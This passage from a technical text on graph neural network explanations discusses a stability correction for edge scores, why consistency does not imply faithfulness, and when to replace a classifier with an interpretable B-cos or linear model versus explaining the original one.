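where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 gets 0.54, and an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and moves ahead. The correction needs one extra run of the network and added 4% to 6% to the computing time. It improved the agreement with known answers in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points of AUC.

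But the faithfulness results in the same experiments were mixed, which is to be expected because the network made its prediction with the original scores. If the classifier used an unstable edge, lowering that edge's score makes the explanation tidier but less accurate about that prediction. Briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected explanations removes the mismatch, and it raised accuracy in nearly all cases, but it produces a different classifier.

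Consistency does not establish faithfulness either. In the red-and-blue example, running the network on the green node alone returns the green node, so the explanation is fully consistent, but it does not show why the network answered as it did.

### Replacing the model or explaining the existing one

Replacing the model makes sense when people will need contributions for every future decision and nobody depends on the old model's exact behaviour. A hospital about to train a concept-graph classifier for ultrasound scans is in this position. If it needs scores for relations, a linear layer over measured concepts and relations is the easiest option to check, because every term has a meaning before training starts. If that is not accurate enough, the hospital could try a B-cos network, provided it compares the network with an ordinary GNN on its own scans. A drop in accuracy like the one on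 the molecule datasets could mean more wrong diagnoses, and better explanations might not make up for that.

The new network needs testing as well. With three or four concepts, a program can run the network on every combination of them and compare each concept's contribution with the effect of removing it. Where the two differ, as they do for the wheel in the B-cos example, the doctor should see both numbers.

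An existing model has to be explained as it is when the question is about decisions it has already made, or when it comes from a supplier and the user cannot retrain it. If a patient disputes a diagnosis, or an auditor asks whether a classifier recognises ambulances from the road in the image, examining a more readable network would not settle the matter, because that network didn't make the decisions. The most direct evidence comes from altering the image and rerunning the original model. This would still be necessary if a B-cos network were trained to imitate the original, because its exact contributions would describe only the imitation.
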